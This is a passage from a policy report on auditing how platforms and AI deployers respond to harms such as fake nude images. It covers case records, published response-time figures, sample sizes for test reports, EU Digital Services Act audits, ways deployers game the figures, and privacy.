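The last two steps are the least familiar, and each can produce misleading statistics. Suppose an auditor writes to 400 people whose cases the deployer marked as corrected, and 160 reply. If 120 of them say that the harm has not returned, the deployer will quote 75%. The true share could be from 30% to 90%, because nobody knows what happened to the 240 who didn't reply. The auditor can narrow that range by searching for the picture or asking the chatbot the same question again.

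Outside complaints can show how much is missing from a platform's log. Suppose a helpline, with its clients' consent, gives the auditor the dates of 200 reports it helped to file, and the auditor finds only 150 of them in the log. If other people's notices are missing equally often, a platform that logged 3,000 notices received about 4,000 (3,000 / 0.75). The real number is probably higher, because a helpline knows how to file a report properly and other people's notices are more likely to go unlogged. Matching individual cases would also help to resolve discrepancies like the one between Instagram's and Red Barnet's figures for how long trusted flaggers wait.

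### The case record

Eight dates cover most of what an auditor needs:

| Date | What happened | Who else can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The harm began (exact, estimated or unknown) | Sometimes the person harmed |
| Detection | The deployer's software or staff first flagged it | Usually nobody |
| Notice | Someone first reported it, by any route | Whoever reported it |
| Receipt | The deployer acknowledged the notice | Whoever reported it |
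| Decision | The deployer decided what to do and told the person | The person |
| Containment | The harm stopped growing | The person or an inspector |
| Repair | The deployer had redone later decisions and repaid losses | The person, their bank or another agency |
| Check | Someone verified that the correction had lasted | The person |

The record also needs some fields that aren't dates of this kind:

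- a code that links all the cases of one person
- the kind of harm and the route by which the notice came in
- the reason for any rejection, and the result of any appeal
- the level the case has reached, from Open to Restored
- the date on which any part of the harm became irreversible
- a link to the earlier case if the harm has returned

For the hypothetical tenant described earlier, the auditor could calculate both the 54-day and 146-day figures from the record, regardless of which one the city published.

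The EU's database of moderation decisions has no field for when the platform detected a post or first heard about it. Adding one would let a regulator separate the time before the platform knew about a post from the time it then took to act. In the Instagram deepfake case that reached the Oversight Board, for example, the field would have contained the date of Meta's own flag. Apollo Research's proposal for AI laboratories also depends on such a date.

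### Six figures to publish

Suppose a platform receives 1,000 justified notices about fake nudes in January, and the auditor follows each for 90 days. The platform could then publish:

| Figure | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Median time from notice to containment | 20 hours |
| 90th percentile, the time within which nine in ten cases were contained | 12 days |
| Share still open after 90 days | 4% |
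| Completeness, as the share that reached Cleared or higher | 61% |
| Recurrence, as the share of contained cases that came back within 90 days | 8% |
| Wrongful corrections, as the share of all removals that turned out to be mistaken | 3% |

The median alone would make this platform look fast, although one victim in ten waited 12 days or more and 40 people were still waiting after three months. If 12% of the cases were still open at day 90, the 90th percentile would be unknown, and the platform would have to publish it as "more than 90 days". It should not substitute a figure calculated only from closed cases.

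The platform should publish separate figures for each kind of harm and each starting point, along with the number of cases. It should count harms that were already irreversible separately.

In *Hey Platforms*, published by Techdirt, Riana Pfefferkorn asks for several figures on the Take It Down Act besides the time to removal. They include the share of requests that platforms reject as invalid, the number of removals they later reverse, and the names of companies that file requests on other people's behalf. Pfefferkorn also asks how platforms count a picture that fits several categories. A nude selfie of a minor, for example, could count under the Act, child abuse law, copyright law or the platform's own rules. If the platform files it under copyright, it will be missing from the figures on intimate images. Pfefferkorn thought it reasonable to expect these figures by the end of 2026.

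### How many test reports are enough?

If a deployer handles a share *p* of reports on time, and each report is independent, the chance that it handles all *n* test reports on time is *pⁿ*. For *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 59, this is 4.8%, and it is lower for any smaller *p*. An auditor who sees 59 out of 59 test reports handled on time can therefore say with 95% confidence that the deployer handles at least 95% of reports on time.

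| Test reports, all handled on time | Share on time, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 16 | At least 83% |
| 25 | At least 89% |
| 29 | At least 90% |
| 59 | At least 95% |
| 299 | At least 99% |

The same arithmetic works without a deadline, which is useful under laws that only require prompt action. If the slowest of 59 responses took 70 hours, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the deployer handles at least 95% of such reports within 70 hours. If the deployer never answers one of the 59 reports, the auditor cannot give an upper limit.

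Punishing a single late report would punish many good deployers, however, because a deployer that handles 99% of reports on time has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 59. It makes more sense to respond to a miss with a larger test. With 181 reports, the auditor can allow up to four late ones and still conclude, with the same confidence, that the deployer handles at least 95% on time. A deployer that manages 99% would pass this larger test about 96% of the time.

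Clustering weakens all these results. If an inspector posts ten pictures from one account, a reviewer may deal with all ten together, as X seems to have done with each invented woman's pictures in the 2024 test. Statisticians describe how alike the results within a group are with a number, ρ, that runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). For groups of *m* reports, dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ gives roughly the number of independent reports that the test is worth. Here is the result for 60 reports from six accounts, all handled on time:

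| ρ | Worth this many independent reports | Share on time, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | At least 95% |
| 0.1 | 32 | At least 91% |
| 0.5 | 11 | At least 76% |
| 1 | 6 | At least 61% |

The auditor can't estimate ρ from a perfect score, since every result is the same. It is safer to use a new account for each report and spread the reports over different days, wordings and reviewers.

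Each result applies only to the kind of report the inspectors filed. Testing five kinds of harm in each of the EU's 24 official languages, with 59 reports for each combination, would take 7,080 reports. A regulator would probably test the most serious harms in a few languages each year and choose the languages without telling the platforms.

### The EU's yearly audits

The Digital Services Act already requires an independent audit of the largest platforms and search engines every year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules and gives auditors much of what the six steps need. Platforms must let them see personal data, internal systems and information that contractors hold. Auditors choose their own samples without interference from the platform and must justify the sample size. They must also check the platform's published figures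 for material error, and this check should cover its median response times.

In practice, auditors test small samples. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) examined the first round of 19 audits. EY, which audited Facebook, Instagram and Google's services among others, typically tests 25 items from a pool of more than 250. If all 25 are on time, the auditor can claim only that at least 89% of all responses were on time. Facebook receives about 128,600 notices of illegal content a month, so even with a perfect sample, about 14,500 responses a month could be late.

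If EY finds a problem among the 25 cases, it tests at least 15 more. One late case in 40 also supports the conclusion that at least about 89% of cases were handled on time, though with slightly less confidence, because the auditor added the extra cases only after seeing a failure. Zalando's auditor, Deloitte, tested 16 notices against a 30-day limit for replies, which is a very long time for someone waiting for a fake nude to come down. If all 16 had passed, the result would support the conclusion that at least 83% were handled on time.

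Auditors under the Digital Services Act base their criteria on each platform's own benchmarks. The Act sets no deadline in hours, so a platform with a lenient internal target can pass with response times that would fail a platform with a stricter target. The code on hate speech is an exception because it sets a 24-hour target. Five of the seven large platforms that signed the code included results on it in their 2025 audits, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, and all seven should do so in 2026.

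The best overview of the audit results is KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which covers 23 services. KPMG is itself one of the main auditors. Results were worst on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform decided about their notice and how they can challenge it, with 43% of the reports giving a negative opinion, up from 15% a year earlier.

It would be wrong to conclude that 43% of platforms respond too slowly. A platform can fail this duty by sending a prompt message that leaves out the right to appeal. The duty to process notices in a timely and careful way is closer to time to remediation, and negative opinions on it fell from 36% to 14%. KPMG reports that auditors found other problems with timing:

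- Acknowledgements of notices were late or missing, which leaves the victim without proof of when she complained.
- Some platforms dealt with appeals late or were slow to tell users the outcome. Negative opinions on telling users rose from 15% to 24%.
- Negative opinions on the duty to give trusted flaggers priority rose from none to 23%.
- Platforms had made short-term fixes, but there was little evidence that these lasted.

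An audit opinion also can't replace a published time. "Negative" could describe a platform that answers two hours late or one that never answers.

The audits are also weakened by the auditors' lack of independence, since platforms choose and pay them. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes how the consultancy FTI gave X negative conclusions in the first round on how it handled risks to society. X did not follow the recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, for the next round. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold judgment in many cases where the Commission is already investigating. As a result, auditors often give no opinion on the platforms the Commission is most worried about. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion in the second round for this reason. A regulator that wanted reliable figures on response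 times would do better to choose the auditor itself and bill the platform.

The third round of reports has begun to appear. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe a searchable library of them, which should make it easier to compare how auditors test response times. They caution that the reports assess compliance with the Act and don't establish whether users are safe.

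ChatGPT will be the first chatbot to go through this audit process. Under the Commission's rules, the audited period starts four months after the company learns of its designation, and the auditor must finish within a year of that start. OpenAI's first audit report should therefore be ready by about January 2028.

### Complaints about banks and recalls of cars

In Britain, a financial firm has eight weeks to send a final response to most complaints. A customer who has heard nothing by then can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, so the firm can't delay the case by not answering. Firms also report to the Financial Conduct Authority how many complaints they closed within eight weeks and how many took longer.

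American law on car recalls is stricter about the repair itself. If a manufacturer chooses to repair a defective car and hasn't repaired it adequately within 60 days of the owner bringing it in, the law presumes the repair took too long unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. The owner may then be entitled to a replacement or a refund. Manufacturers also regularly report to the safety regulator how many recalled cars they have repaired.

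Those recall figures include cars whose owners never complained, and AI regulators could require similarly complete figures. A deployer that finds a fault in its system would list everyone affected and report each quarter how many of their cases it had corrected. The Dutch benefits agency instead waited for parents to apply for redress, and nobody knows how many victims never did.

### Gaming the figures

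Deployers will try to improve their figures in ways that don't help anyone, especially if fines depend on them.

The easiest way for a deployer to make its response times look shorter is to close cases early. Meta's system did this with the report about the Indian public figure, though probably to clear a backlog. A regulator can counter this by sampling closed cases and checking whether the harm persists. If a reported picture is still up, the case is reopened and its response time still counts from the original notice.

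A deployer can also keep difficult notices out of its figures by rejecting them as invalid. Publishing the rejection rate helps but doesn't show whether the rejections were right, since a platform with a confusing form receives many invalid notices. Test reports can help because the inspector knows they are valid. If a platform rejects 12 of 59 valid test reports, it is wrongly rejecting about a fifth of them. The auditor should also have an independent reviewer reassess a sample of the real rejections.

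Restarting the clock is harder to spot. Suppose a woman reports a picture, the platform asks her for a link ten days later, she answers the next day, and the platform removes the picture the day after that. Counting from her answer gives a response time of one day. The platform should count from her first report and pause only while it waits for her, which gives 11 days. If someone posts the same picture again, the platform should report the total time for that victim.

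Hiding the complaint form reduces the number of cases and may leave only the most determined complainants. Inspectors can measure how hard it is to complain by counting the steps from a logged-out browser to a finished report. According to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), commitments that the Commission made binding on 30 November 2026 require Meta to put its reporting tools for illegal content on Facebook and Instagram within two clicks, down from between 11 and 20. Users will choose from common categories instead of writing a legal explanation, and Meta will remove messages suggesting that they see a lawyer first.

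Users will have waited almost three years for that correction, a simpler form. The Commission opened its case in April 2024, and Meta has four months from the end of November 2026 to comply. A regulator that audits response times should probably also publish how long its own cases take.

A platform that automatically deletes everything people report will have an excellent median response time but will also delete lawful pictures. To detect this, inspectors can pair each valid test report with an invalid one, such as a complaint about a picture that they posted themselves with the consent of the person shown. A platform that removes both within an hour isn't checking the reports. Similarly, a chatbot's filter may block every answer about a name, which inspectors can detect by asking about other people who share the name.

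Deployers may also learn to recognise an auditor's test reports. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests, and a platform could give priority to new accounts that look like a regulator's. To detect this, the auditor can compare response times for test reports with those for similar real cases in the logs. If the platform answers the tests in five hours and real victims in sixty, the test results don't show how long victims wait.

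That comparison only works if the deployer has not falsified the logs. As one safeguard, the deployer could send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each day's log. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the cases, but it would no longer match the log if someone later changed a date.

### Small deployers

The EU's yearly audits apply only to the largest services, and Google (2025) notes that each service pays for its own. A letting agency that screens tenants with AI can't afford anything similar, but it could keep the case record in a spreadsheet. Recording 40 complaints a year at 15 minutes each would take ten hours.

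Statistics are less useful when a deployer has only 40 cases. The 90th percentile depends on the four or five slowest, so one unusual complaint can double it. An auditor can read all 40 files instead of sampling them. For test reports, the regulator could group deployers that use the same product and file two reports with each of 30 agencies. The result would describe the group rather than any single agency, and the reports would not be independent if all 30 agencies sent their complaints to the same supplier.

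Exempting small deployers completely would be a mistake, because they can do serious harm. A benefits office with 2,000 clients can make someone homeless, while a photo-sharing app with two million users may do little worse than lock people out. The duty to keep records should instead depend on the kind of decision, and the duty to pay for an audit on the deployer's size.

### Privacy

A complete case record is dangerous to the people in it, because blackmailers could use something like a list of people who have reported fake nudes of themselves, with names and dates. Deployers can store names separately and use codes in the record, keep a digital fingerprint of each picture instead of the picture, and let auditors read the files only on a secure system. When a case ends, they can delete most of the content and keep the dates. They still have to keep some record of the harm, since nobody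 can check whether a false story about Holmen has reappeared without knowing what the story was.

Contacting complainants carries risks. A letter about an intimate image could reach the abusive partner who posted it, and some victims don't want a reminder. The reporting form could ask people whether an auditor may contact them, and how. This will lower the response rate, but that is better than frightening victims.

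Published figures can also identify people when the numbers are small. If a report lists one case of a deepfake at a school in a small town, people there will probably know who was depicted. Regulators should combine such cases into larger groups, even though this makes the figures less detailed.

### Who holds the logs

Often no single organisation has the whole record. If a city buys a fraud detection system, the supplier knows what the model flagged, the city knows whose payments it stopped and who complained, and the tax office knows whose refund it held back. Each can report a short response time even when the person waited much longer. If a tenant complains to the city on 8 March, the city tells the supplier on 20 March, and the supplier corrects the flag on 22 March, the supplier can truthfully report a response time of two days although the tenant waited 14.

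The organisation that took the decision should be responsible for the full record, because it is the one the affected person can find. Its contract with the supplier could require both to use the same case number and pass on their dates. The EU's audit rules already take this approach by requiring a platform to help its auditor even when a contractor holds the information.

The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control, generally for at least six months. Six months is too short for a harm that lasts as long as Robodebt did. A victim who learns of a false flag after seven months may find that nobody can show where it came from. Once someone complains, the deployer and the provider should have to keep the relevant logs until the case is closed and the final check is done.

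Some harms begin without a usable log. When someone makes a fake nude with a model running on his own computer, no provider can see what he did, and the record begins only when the picture reaches a platform. An audit can still time the platform's response, but it can only estimate when the harm began.
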